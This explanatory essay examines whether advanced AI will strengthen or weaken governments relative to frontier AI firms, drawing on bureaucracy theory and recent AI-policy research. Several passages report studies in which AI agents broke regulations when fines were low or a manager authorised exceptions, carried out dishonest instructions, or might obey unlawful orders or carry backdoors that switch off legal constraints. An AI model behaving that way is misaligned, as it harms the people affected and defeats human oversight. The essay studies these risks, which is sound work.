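# How advanced AI could change state capacity, bureaucracy and the balance of power between governments and private firms

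## What state capacity and bureaucracy are

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, paying pensions and enforcing rules, and to find out what is happening in the country. Governments rely mostly on bureaucracy for this, meaning administration by salaried officials who follow written rules within a hierarchy. Those officials spend much of their time reading, checking, writing and deciding, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a good deal of this work. Citizens and firms use the same systems, though, and a small number of private firms, the frontier AI companies, train and control the most capable ones. So AI could increase state capacity, but it could also help the people and firms a government tries to tax, regulate or police more than it helps the government.

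### State capacity and its kinds

Political scientists have used the term "state capacity" loosely. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define it as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defending against outside threats, keeping order at home, providing the administration and basic infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. From these functions they derive three kinds of capacity. Fiscal capacity, which they call extractive, is the ability to raise revenue, coercive capacity is the ability to compel by force, and administrative capacity is the ability to deliver services and apply rules. They include record-keeping in administrative capacity, but other researchers treat informational capacity, the ability to know what is happening in society, as a fourth kind. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*,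 measure it by whether a state runs a reliable census, publishes statistical yearbooks, keeps civil and population registers and has a statistics agency.

The kinds of state capacity depend on one another. To tax people, a government has to reach them, keep records on them, employ collectors it can trust with the money, and punish evasion. Hanson and Sigman combined indicators for their three kinds from 1960 to 2015 and found the three strongly related. A tool that improves one kind may therefore achieve little if the others don't improve. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting because it had no clear process for following up the flags.

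Capacity differs from legal authority, which is the right to make a decision. A legislature may have the right to tax an asset that its agencies cannot find. Capacity also differs from the size of government. Francis Fukuyama, whom Hanson and Sigman cite, separates the scope of a state (how much it tries to do) from its strength (how well it does it). He describes the United States as a state of fairly limited scope that enforces its laws strongly within that scope. Other states have large ministries whose orders change very little. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines capacity most generally, as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. On that definition, measuring capacity requires showing that outcomes changed, and counting officials or AI licences is not enough.

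### Despotic and infrastructural power

People who call a state powerful can mean two quite different things, and Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, pulls them apart. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's image for despotic power is a Red Queen who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish, provided the person is at hand. Out of her sight, her subjects were fairly safe. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot kill or expropriate their opponents, yet their government can tax incomes at source, call up stored information about almost anyone and enforce its will within the day nearly anywhere. Crossing the two kinds of power gives Mann four types of state:

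| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (Rome, Assyria, Egypt) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann thinks despotism probably reduced the reach of the Nazi and Soviet regimes somewhat. Neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

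State capacity is close to infrastructural power. Hanson and Sigman deliberately exclude despotic power from the concept because it concerns the type of regime a country has. In practice, the two kinds of power are not always separate. Sidney Tarrow warns in *Mann, war, and cyberspace* that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though he adds that it also gives firms and civil society groups channels to contest state actions.

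In Mann's account, infrastructural power grew through techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and measures, and faster roads, ships and telegraphs. None of these belonged to the state alone. Merchants could also read, for example, so Mann denies that any such technique necessarily changes the relation between a state and its society. AI looks like another such technique, but who owns the equipment matters more than it did for literacy. Wang (2025) compares four countries' AI programmes in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* and observes that dominant technology corporations control digital infrastructure, and that states must often partner with them to carry out policies.

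### Why governments use bureaucracies

The standard explanation of bureaucracy comes from *Economy and Society* by the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), which his widow published after his death. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that he was describing an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare real offices with. In Weber's chapter in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*, rules fix what each office may deal with. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal decisions to a higher office through a regulated channel. Officials work from written files. They train for the job, do it full time, keep public money apart from their own, and apply general rules that a newcomer can learn.

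Before bureaucracy, many states relied on notables, men of standing who governed part-time and for honour. Weber thought trained officials outperformed notables much as machines outperform handwork, because they were faster, more precise, more continuous and often cheaper in the end. They also decided cases "without regard for persons", as people demanding equality before the law wanted, and Weber thought bureaucracy and mass democracy grew together for that reason. Similarly, McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that bureaucracies have lasted for centuries because they work, and that AI will make societies more complex, so governments will need capable bureaucracies at least as much as before.

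An impersonal bureaucracy will also serve whoever gets control of it. Weber noted that an occupying army need only replace the top officials, and the rest carry on. He saw private business as the one exception to the bureaucracy's superior knowledge. Firms know their own field better than the authorities who try to steer them, because a firm that miscalculates may go under, while an official whose statistics are wrong loses nothing directly.

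### Getting officials to do what they are told

Trained officials are hard to command because they know more than the people giving the orders. Weber described the political master, whether a king or an elected parliament, as "a dilettante facing the expert". The experts protect their advantage with official secrecy. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing notions. To counter this, some rulers have put experts on councils to check one another, and the Persian government had telegraph officials report provincial events directly to the Shah, bypassing local authorities.

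In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied officials at the bottom of the hierarchy who deal directly with citizens, including teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges. They have wide discretion, which is the room to decide how a rule applies to a case. He argued that their decisions and shortcuts effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Adding rules does not necessarily limit this discretion. American welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that no clerk could follow them all, and police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law.

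In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects by race, Boston's housing authority tried to take away its staff's choice over where to place applicants. It told them to offer places only in the projects with the three highest vacancy rates. Applicants who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the plan and wanted to keep favouring their traditional clients, particularly elderly poor whites. They told those clients how to qualify as emergencies, mislaid other applicants' files and failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

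Discretion can be a way to avoid harsh outcomes as well as a form of disobedience. When New York State brought in mandatory sentences for drug dealers, addicts on methadone who had sold an occasional dose faced life imprisonment, and District Attorney Richard Kuh began charging them with lesser crimes than the ones they had committed. Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove discretion from this kind of work, because many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance and people want compassion from a judge as well as impartiality. He also thought discretion sustained the workers' self-regard and their clients' belief that somebody could help them. He wrote that society was not ready to hand such decisions to "machines and programmed formats".

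In 1980 a programmed format meant a checklist. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction. It does not need an instruction for every contingency, and a central office could give every copy the same orders. It also has no old clients to look after. But it might not apply the rules as intended, and people might not be able to tell whether it had.

### Legibility

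Officials can apply a rule only to people and things they can identify. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott uses "legibility" to mean how far a government can see, count and record its society, and he describes how states standardised measures, mapped landholdings and imposed official languages. In a passage that appears in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), he writes that the purpose was to simplify "taxation, conscription, and prevention of rebellion". Villagers who measure grain in their own baskets and hold land by custom understand these arrangements, but a tax official from the capital cannot until someone maps the land and enforces a standard bushel.

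A state's simplified records leave things out, and much of Scott's book describes planners who relied on them, ignored local knowledge and did lasting damage to forests, farms and cities. AI could make a society more or less legible to the state, since software that can read a society's records can also help people obscure them.

### The narrow corridor

More state capacity is not always good for the people a state governs. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only in a corridor where state and society are both strong. On one side of the corridor is the absent Leviathan (Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), which is too weak to govern. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Political Economy of Weak States* (2017), describe it as marked by the dominance of the strong over the weak and no public services. On the other side is the despotic Leviathan,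 a state that dominates society.

In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that states develop the greatest capacity when they constantly compete with civil society, not when nobody can resist them. In a later version of the theory, *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023), elites build state capacity both because it is productive and because it helps them control society. Society can respond by building its own capacity for collective action. The outcome depends on the starting point, with the state staying weak if society begins much stronger and turning despotic if the elite does. This result comes from a model, and a country's actual history may have other causes, but it gives a reason to doubt that a government gains in the long run by using a new technology to silence its critics.

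Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to AI, which they think could push countries out of the corridor in either direction. Both sides are always trying to extend their power, and a new technology can shift the balance from outside, so a country stays in the corridor only by continually adjusting its institutions.

### A disability claim from application to appeal

A warehouse worker injures her back, cannot return to her job and applies for a disability benefit. Procedures differ between countries, but handling her claim involves broadly the same kinds of work almost everywhere.

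A claim starts with a form. A clerk reads it, notices what is missing and tells the claimant what evidence she will need. An AI agent could do nearly all of this at any hour and in most languages, and the claimant may well have her own agent fill in the form. Some claimants would still do better with a person, particularly those whose condition makes it hard for them to describe it.

Next, staff check her identity, her earnings or contributions, and the date she stopped work against records. This takes little discretion, and an AI agent could do it wherever the agency's databases are accurate and connected. Where they are not, someone has to write to the employer and follow up if there is no reply. An AI agent can do that too, but it cannot make employers keep accurate records.

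Next, someone reads the medical evidence, a thick file of doctors' notes, and picks out what bears on her ability to work. An AI agent could read the file faster than any official and point out its contradictions. If the agency wants a physical examination, it still needs a clinician to do it in person.

An assessor now has to judge whether she meets a legal test such as "unable to work". Back pain often does not show on a scan, so the assessor must decide how far to believe her and what work a person of her age and training could still do. Bullock and colleagues summarise earlier research on AI in government as reserving full autonomy for decisions that were clear, repeatable and fairly simple, which this one is not. They expect more general systems to change that, and foresee "artificial bureaucrats" that exercise judgement across a whole role. An AI agent can already write a reasoned recommendation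 on a file like hers. Whether it may make the decision depends on legal authority and on who answers for the decision if it is wrong.

The agency then writes to her. AI systems are good at explaining a refusal in plain language, and probably do it better than the standard letters many agencies send. But the letter must give the reasons that actually produced the decision, and a fluent system can write a convincing explanation for a decision that someone else made for other reasons.

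If she wins, the agency pays her, reviews her case from time to time and recovers any overpayment. It enforces its decisions mostly by stopping or reducing payments. Software can do that with no official present, so a mistake can reach many households before anyone looks at a file. Enforcement that requires force, such as an eviction or an arrest, still needs people.

If she loses, she can appeal, perhaps first to another official and then to a tribunal, whose members reread the file, hear her case, make a new decision and give their reasons. An AI agent could assemble the papers, find comparable cases, help her argue her own and draft the ruling. But an appeal is valuable because someone independent reviews the original decision, and a second copy of the model that made the decision would not be very independent.

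### Five views of what AI will change

People who expect AI to strengthen governments argue first that it makes administration cheaper. Monitoring people, checking claims and deciding cases have always required large staffs. At a lower cost, governments could enforce rules that they now enforce only sporadically. This could lead to better services or to a despotic state.

Those who expect governments to grow weaker reply that everyone else has AI tools too, and is quicker to use them. They point to an adoption gap, meaning that private firms have put AI to more use than government agencies have. Citizens, companies and criminals could use it to overwhelm agencies with paperwork, hide their activities or replace services the state used to provide, and the country would move towards the absent Leviathan.

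Others think power will pass to the frontier AI companies. A government that runs its administration on models it cannot build or fully inspect would depend on the firms that control them, much as the rulers Weber described depended on officials who knew more than they did.

Other writers argue that governments will keep control of the companies. The companies' data centres, chips and staff are all in some state's territory. That state can tax, license, subsidise or prosecute a company or, as a last resort, seize its assets, and a technical lead gives the company little protection against a court order that police can enforce.

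Sceptics of all four positions say that institutions limit how much AI can change. Laws, budgets, procurement rules, trade unions, courts and habit govern how an agency works, and they change slowly. The sceptics have in mind evidence such as Lipsky's housing clerks.

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people can investigate. Do AI tools improve administration once they are past the trial stage, and who corrects automated decisions that are wrong? Can regulators keep up with the companies they oversee, and can agencies keep up with applicants who also use AI? Does surveillance keep rulers in power? When governments and technology companies have clashed, which side backed down? Did print, the telegraph, punched cards and computers do more for states or for firms?

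## The case that AI strengthens governments

Most governments have more rules than they can enforce. Agencies inspect a few factories and audit a few taxpayers but leave the rest alone, because every case takes up an official's time. If AI can do much of that work cheaply, a government could enforce far more of its existing rules.

In the hopeful version of this view, AI improves ordinary administration. Bullock and colleagues give the example of American tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. Part of the reason is that the agency's crude audit software can handle only simple returns like theirs. A more capable system could consider the context of a small discrepancy before anyone opened an audit, and could also examine the complicated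 returns of the rich.

The fear is that a ruler who wants to stay in power could use the same abilities to watch critics closely, punish them for offences that nearly everyone commits, and stop depending on officials and soldiers who might refuse to help.

### Cheaper monitoring and cheaper judgement

Bullock and colleagues note that the shift from cash to electronic payments made economic activity much more legible to governments and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. AI could likewise let agencies examine material that they collect but don't have the staff to review. Police usually go through security-camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas a model could analyse every feed continuously. Bullock and colleagues expect that as monitoring gets cheaper, governments will enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor things that nobody monitored before.

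Some of the labour savings from AI are already large. In a lecture on presidential power, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that used to take 2,000. Whether closer surveillance keeps a ruler in power is a separate empirical question.

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has time to act on what it finds. The tax department, for example, identified fictitious firms but then failed to pursue them. AI agents' ability to exercise discretion may therefore be the most important way AI strengthens governments. Bullock and colleagues imagine one agent reviewing the licensing regulations, another checking the case law and a third contacting outside parties for missing information. A human administrator then approves or rejects their combined recommendation. If AI agents become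 better and cheaper than officials at most such tasks, they argue, good government would practically require handing the tasks over, and civil servants would mostly supervise. Only trials in working agencies can show how much governments would gain in practice.

### The arithmetic of enforcement

Suppose an agency has $10 million a year to police a million firms. If each audit costs $1,000, it can audit 10,000 firms a year, or 1% of them, but if the cost falls to $10, it can audit them all.

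Cheaper audits also reduce the penalties needed to deter evasion. As *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) explains, the economist Gary Becker (1968) formalised the idea that rational actors comply when the penalty they expect exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average gain or loss. If it would gain G from evasion and the chance of an audit is p, the penalty must be at least G / p to make evasion pointless. For a gain of $500, that is $50,000 if the chance of an audit is 1%, and $500 if an audit is certain.

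A state that audited everyone could deter more evasion while punishing each evader less. Many small firms could not pay a $50,000 penalty, and a court might hesitate to ruin a business over $500.

The calculation assumes that a $10 audit settles the matter. An AI system that caught only half the evaders would double the necessary penalty, to $1,000, which is still far below $50,000. Mistakes and disputes matter more. If audits wrongly accused 1% of honest firms, and nearly all firms were honest, auditing everyone would produce about 10,000 false accusations a year, compared with about 100 before. Someone would have to look into them. Suppose the system flags 5% of the firms it audits, and each flag takes $1,000 of an official's time. The average audit then costs $60, and the agency can reach only a sixth of the firms:

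| Cost of auditing | Firms reached | Chance of an audit | Penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per audit | 10,000 | 1% | $50,000 |
| $10 per audit | 1,000,000 | 100% | $500 |
| $10 per audit, plus $1,000 for each of the 5% flagged | about 167,000 | about 17% | $3,000 |

Even on these assumptions, the agency reaches almost 17 times as many firms as it did before. As firms learned that evasion was no longer profitable, the agency would probably flag fewer of them and could follow up on a larger share of those it flagged. But most of its budget would still go on human labour, so the gain depends heavily on how much of the follow-up an AI agent is allowed to do.

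People do not always respond to penalties as Becker's theory predicts. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and late collections increased because parents treated the fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues found a similar effect in some AI agents. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, though five models still complied every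 time. If firms leave such decisions to agents that weigh fines against savings, a government may need cheap audits just to maintain current compliance.

### Rules written for lenient enforcement

Legislatures have set many penalties on the assumption that officials would catch few offenders and overlook trivial offences. The firm facing a $50,000 penalty and a 1% chance of an audit has an expected penalty of $500. If the agency starts auditing everyone and keeps the penalty the same, the expected penalty rises a hundredfold without anyone voting for a harsher law. Rozenshtein thinks this would happen across American law, because Congress set severe penalties expecting prosecutors to concentrate on serious cases.

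Bullock and colleagues illustrate the problem with stop signs. Human drivers regularly roll through them when the junction is empty. Bullock and colleagues think the law forbids this so that traffic officers can use their discretion in borderline cases. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software did the same, and in 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made Tesla recall it. The regulator did not need to catch anyone at a junction, because the behaviour was in the software. Bullock and colleagues think people would consider this level of enforcement draconian if a government imposed it on human drivers. They also suggest that strict enforcement could expose bad laws and push legislatures to fix them.

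But fixing a law takes time, and in the meantime the executive can choose whether to enforce it. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering a single system to identify every foreigner who has overstayed a visa, and immigration officers carrying out its millions of instructions. The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and he suggests that a president could read this as permitting, or even requiring, total enforcement.

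Selective enforcement is probably a greater danger than total enforcement, which would be visible and would anger many voters. A government with evidence against nearly everyone can prosecute whomever it likes, and each prosecution will look well founded. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, warn that AI agents at the IRS could select political opponents for audit without leaving a record of a conscious decision that the victims could challenge in court.

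### Losing the officials who might refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. The leader needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and workers to keep the economy running afterwards. If AI agents did enough of this work, the leader could manage without many of these people. The paper cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power.

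AI could weaken this check even if the officials kept their jobs. American presidents have found it hard to control a civil service of nearly three million people. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders and see nothing happen. Rozenshtein argues that AI removes this obstacle. In 2025, he reports, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Similar software could search all their messages for signs of dissent. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could also check every memo against the president's likely wishes, including on subjects the president had never thought about.

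Replacing officials with AI agents would go further, because the agents have no reason to fear prison or disgrace. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in a Supreme Court case, where a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could be prosecuted if they didn't, but a team of AI agents trained only to be loyal might carry out the order.

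In a less dramatic example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine that a prisoner needs to save his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it would not count as a "person" under that law. He could not sue the medical staff either, because the agent had deceived them, and in some states he could not sue the state itself.

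Some experimental evidence suggests that machines refuse dishonest instructions less often than people do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people gave instructions to human or machine agents. The machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from helping a coup, but the result makes it hard to assume that AI agents would refuse where officials do.

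Officials also refuse orders for bad reasons. The Boston housing clerks resisted racial integration, and Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees against serfdom. A government that could rely on its staff would get more done, which is part of the hopeful case for AI in government. Rozenshtein still thinks bureaucratic friction is a protection worth keeping. He is probably right about the extreme cases, because a country can recover from the harm done by everyday obstruction but may not recover from a successful coup.

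Some writers doubt that AI agents would make rulers safer. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they control people through threats and appeals to loyalty, and neither works on a machine. This is a serious problem if the agents act unpredictably, but a ruler whose agents reliably follow his orders needs neither threats nor loyalty. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases the state's capacity but makes the ruler dependent on the agents and the companies that provide them. A ruler might replace thousands of officials who could refuse his orders with a few engineers who could also refuse. He would have fewer people to win over or intimidate, but any one of them could do him more harm.

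### Building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents could themselves be a check. They propose "law-following AI" for high-stakes government work: agents that serve their superiors loyally but refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their boss into trouble. Current models can read laws as written, without the translation into computer code that earlier scholars assumed would be necessary. The law would have to change, because it imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily any rights. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a specified test of obedience to the law.

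Many current agents would fail a demanding test. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that giving agents the text of the relevant European law helped but did not guarantee compliance. In the purchasing experiment, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and many agents stopped following the rule when a manager authorised an exception or asked them to save money.

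These are minor commercial rules, and an agent that copies a website against its owner's wishes might still refuse to help kill a politician. The effect of the manager's authorisation is more worrying, because the illegal orders that officials ought to refuse nearly always have a superior's authorisation.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the political case by testing how 24 models respond to requests for help in taking power from someone else. On average the models refused 23.6% of these requests, and 41.3% of those in which a whole society would lose power. Refusal was not always the right answer, since some requests concerned ordinary matters such as rivalry at work, and none specified illegal means. The differences between models matter more than the averages, because a ruler who wanted obedient agents could choose a model that rarely refuses. Across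 all the requests that involved a shift of power, the most compliant model refused 1.0% and the least compliant 35.1%. With an open-weights model, which anyone can download and modify, the ruler could also train away many of the remaining refusals. Someone the ruler could not dismiss would therefore have to test the models. Even a model that passed every test might contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal constraints, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge.

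Even if all this worked and the agents never broke the law, they would refuse the assassination and the forged doctor's note but not necessarily a lawful order to enforce a harsh law. Rozenshtein argues that most of what he fears falls well within existing presidential powers, and a law-following agent might flag every visa overstay without objection. In New York, it might have charged the methadone patients with the offence that carried life imprisonment, which District Attorney Kuh avoided doing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, recognise the resemblance to perfect enforcement and say that, for many laws, agents should probably not obey perfectly. But then someone has to decide which laws an agent may depart from and how far, which restores some of the discretion the proposal was meant to control.

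Someone also has to decide what the law means when it is unclear. The US president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether requiring AI agents to follow the law would intrude on that authority. If agents had to accept the interpretation of the president's lawyers, a president could get them to carry out an order by having those lawyers declare it legal. Agents that followed the courts' interpretation would protect people better, but most government orders never come before a court, and those that do often reach it after the harm is done.

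## The case that AI weakens governments

A government's capacity depends partly on what the people it governs can do. If a tax office becomes twice as good at finding hidden income while taxpayers become four times as good at hiding it, the office will probably collect less. People who think AI will weaken governments expect such imbalances in many areas at once. Governments may also lose revenue because they raise much of it by taxing wages, and AI could do much of the work people are now paid to do.

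### Why agencies adopt AI late

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind private firms in using AI, as it did with earlier technologies, and for mostly the same reasons. Agencies have few technical staff and too little money to hire more. Their procurement rules are convoluted, and their computer systems are often old, hard to connect and subject to strict security requirements. Officials have little reason to risk trying something new, since they gain almost nothing if it saves money and may be blamed if it fails.

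AI is also difficult for agencies to adopt because it needs well-organised data. Agencies hold much sensitive information under differing rules, and some of it is still on paper. An insurance company with one customer database can give an AI agent access in an afternoon, but a benefits agency may first have to settle which staff and software can lawfully see a claimant's medical file.

Some parts of government adopt AI faster than others. Vaintrob reports that the Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. If that continued, AI could increase a state's coercive capacity while its tax and benefits offices fell behind.

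### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

Vaintrob thinks governments will find it harder to cope with adopting AI late than they did with computers, because AI improves at an accelerating rate. Suppose an agency gets each AI system two years after private firms do. If AI improved by 10 points a year on some scale, the agency would always be 20 points behind. If AI's capability instead doubled every year, the agency would be at 2 when firms reached 8, and at 8 two years later when firms reached 32. The gap would have grown from 6 points to 24, even though the delay was still two years.

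The agency in this example always has a quarter of the firms' capability, so the growing gap hurts it more at some tasks than at others. When an auditor tries to outwit an evader, the ratio between their capabilities may be what matters, and that ratio stays the same. The delay does more harm when firms start doing something the agency's tools cannot follow at all. A regulator whose software can summarise documents has little hope of supervising a company whose AI agents make thousands of trades or design changes a day. The regulator will have the right tools two years later, but by then the company will be doing something new.

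Vaintrob also expects the delay to grow. Firms that use AI well gain profits and experience that help them use the next system, and those that fall behind competitors risk going out of business. Some firms also get early access to new models. Government agencies may find AI agents especially hard to adopt, probably because an agent is most useful when it can search many databases and act on what it finds, and public-sector rules restrict both. If the delay in the example grew from two years to three, the firms' advantage would grow from four times to eight.

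Vaintrob acknowledges that the gap might not widen if AI progress reached a plateau, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government took more direct control of AI development. The forecast therefore assumes that governments carry on as they have.

### Collapse or rushed adoption

Vaintrob describes two ways this could end badly. In the first, which she calls state capacity collapse, the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. Congress would still pass laws and agencies would keep their legal powers, but officials would understand too little of what companies and AI systems were doing to enforce those laws or use those powers.

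She recommends preparing backstops, such as private auditors who could test AI systems on the government's behalf, or institutions in other countries that could take over some of its work. These might prevent a disaster, but they would also make it easier to do without the government. Auditors also cannot force a company to cooperate.

In the second scenario, the government ignores AI for years and then adopts it in a hurry after a crisis or a conspicuous failure. Agencies skip testing, have no staff who understand the systems, and buy whatever is available. Vaintrob thinks rushed adoption becomes more dangerous the longer the government waits. Later systems will be more capable and act more independently, so their mistakes could do more damage, and the government will have less bargaining power if only a few firms sell them. She suggests organising teams of AI experts in advance so that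 they could join agencies at short notice.

A government in the second scenario might look much stronger for a while, since it would suddenly process claims and inspect firms far faster. But it might not be able to tell whether the systems were applying its rules, or to replace them if they weren't. So Vaintrob wants agencies to start early and build expertise gradually, and she warns that careless adoption now would carry many of the same risks.

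### More applications than an office can handle

Agencies would have trouble even if they adopted AI fairly quickly, because their workload depends on how many people apply, complain and appeal. *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, an essay by someone who has been helping an Oregon county that has no AI, gives the example of a homeowner who needs a permit for a new roof. The homeowner's AI fills in the forms perfectly, answers every query and can file public records requests just as easily, while county employees still read each form and request themselves.

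The essay's more interesting claim is that bureaucratic complexity has been holding down demand for government services. Governments don't like to ration services by charging high prices, so they ration them with paperwork, which people must spend time on or pay a professional to do. Some of that complexity surely has other causes, such as decades of added rules, but it deters applicants whether intended or not. An AI agent can fill out a forty-page form for an applicant, so paperwork would deter fewer people.

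Suppose an office receives 900 applications a week and can handle 1,000. Then AI raises applications to 1,300 a week. The office adopts AI too, which raises its capacity by 10% to 1,100, but its backlog grows by 200 a week, or 10,400 in a year. Someone who applies at the end of that year will wait about nine and a half weeks before anyone looks at the application, and after another year the wait will be about 19 weeks.

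Appeals would make this worse. If one decision in ten were appealed, and each appeal took as long as the original decision, the office would have another 110 cases a week, and the backlog would grow by 310 a week instead of 200. Rushing decisions to save time might only lead to more appeals.

To stop the original backlog from growing, the office would have to handle 1,300 cases a week, 30% more than it could before AI. To clear a year's backlog over the following year, it would need to handle 1,500 a week. An office that lets AI agents decide simple cases might manage this, but it would be hard if an official had to read every file, because AI would then speed up only the rest of the work.

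The backlog would not grow forever, because some people would stop applying once the wait got long enough. Delay would then ration the service as paperwork used to, and would be hardest on people who urgently need an answer. The office could also charge a fee, limit how many requests each person may file, or make applicants come in person, but each of these would keep out some people with good claims.

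Some of the extra 400 applicants were presumably always entitled to what they asked for but had been put off by the forms. If so, the office was never able to serve everyone the law said it should, and AI has exposed an existing weakness. An injured warehouse worker whose agent helps her claim a disability benefit is using the system as the legislature intended, but the same office may also have to read hundreds of objections from a company misusing the system to delay an inspection.

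### Hiding from the state

Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to see more of society and people use it to hide. AI could help someone set up an intricate financial structure, invent a synthetic identity or communicate in ways that conventional analysis cannot follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also make society less legible without anyone trying to hide, because there would be so much activity to examine. Cryptocurrency has had mixed effects on legibility. Anyone can inspect every Bitcoin transaction on its public ledger, yet people have used it to launder money because the ledger doesn't include their names.

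Firms could also use AI to hide their activities, which could undo much of the gain from cheaper audits. In the earlier example, an agency with $10 million a year could audit a million firms at $10 each. Suppose AI let every firm divide its business among 50 shell companies for a few dollars apiece. Auditing one firm would then mean auditing 50 companies, at a cost of $500, not counting the work of finding out which shells belonged together. The agency could audit only 20,000 firms a year, or 2% of them, compared with 1% before it had AI.

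Few honest firms would bother with this, and governments can respond without having to outwit the firms that do. They can require companies to register their owners and banks to report payments, and can treat an unexplained structure as suspicious in itself. Bullock and colleagues note that AI could also help officials cope with complicated rules and records. Concealment is likely to succeed most often where people report their own affairs to the state, and least often where someone else has to report them. Wages are hard to hide, for example, because employers usually deduct the tax and send it to the government before paying the worker. A government that raised less from wages would have to rely more on income that is easier to hide.

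### What happens to taxes if labour earns less

Suppose labour receives 60% of national income and pays 30% of it in tax, while capital (the owners of companies, land and machines) receives the other 40% and pays 15%. The government collects 18% of national income from labour and 6% from capital, or 24% altogether. If AI replaces enough workers to cut labour's share to 40%, the government collects 12% from labour and 9% from capital, or 21%. National income would have to grow by about 14% for the government to collect as much money as before.

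The table extends the example to even lower labour shares. The last column gives the tax rate on capital that would keep revenue at 24% of income without growth.

| Labour's share of income | Revenue as a share of income | Growth needed to make up the loss | Capital tax rate that would make it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | none | 15% |
| 40% | 21% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% | 22.5% |
| 0% | 15% | 60% | 24% |

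Economic growth of 14% would make up for the lost revenue. That takes about seven years at 2% a year, and might take much less time if AI had transformed the economy. But workers' earnings would take much longer to recover. When revenue was back to its starting level, workers as a group would still earn almost a quarter less than they did at the start, so the government would have the same amount of money as before and far more people asking for help.

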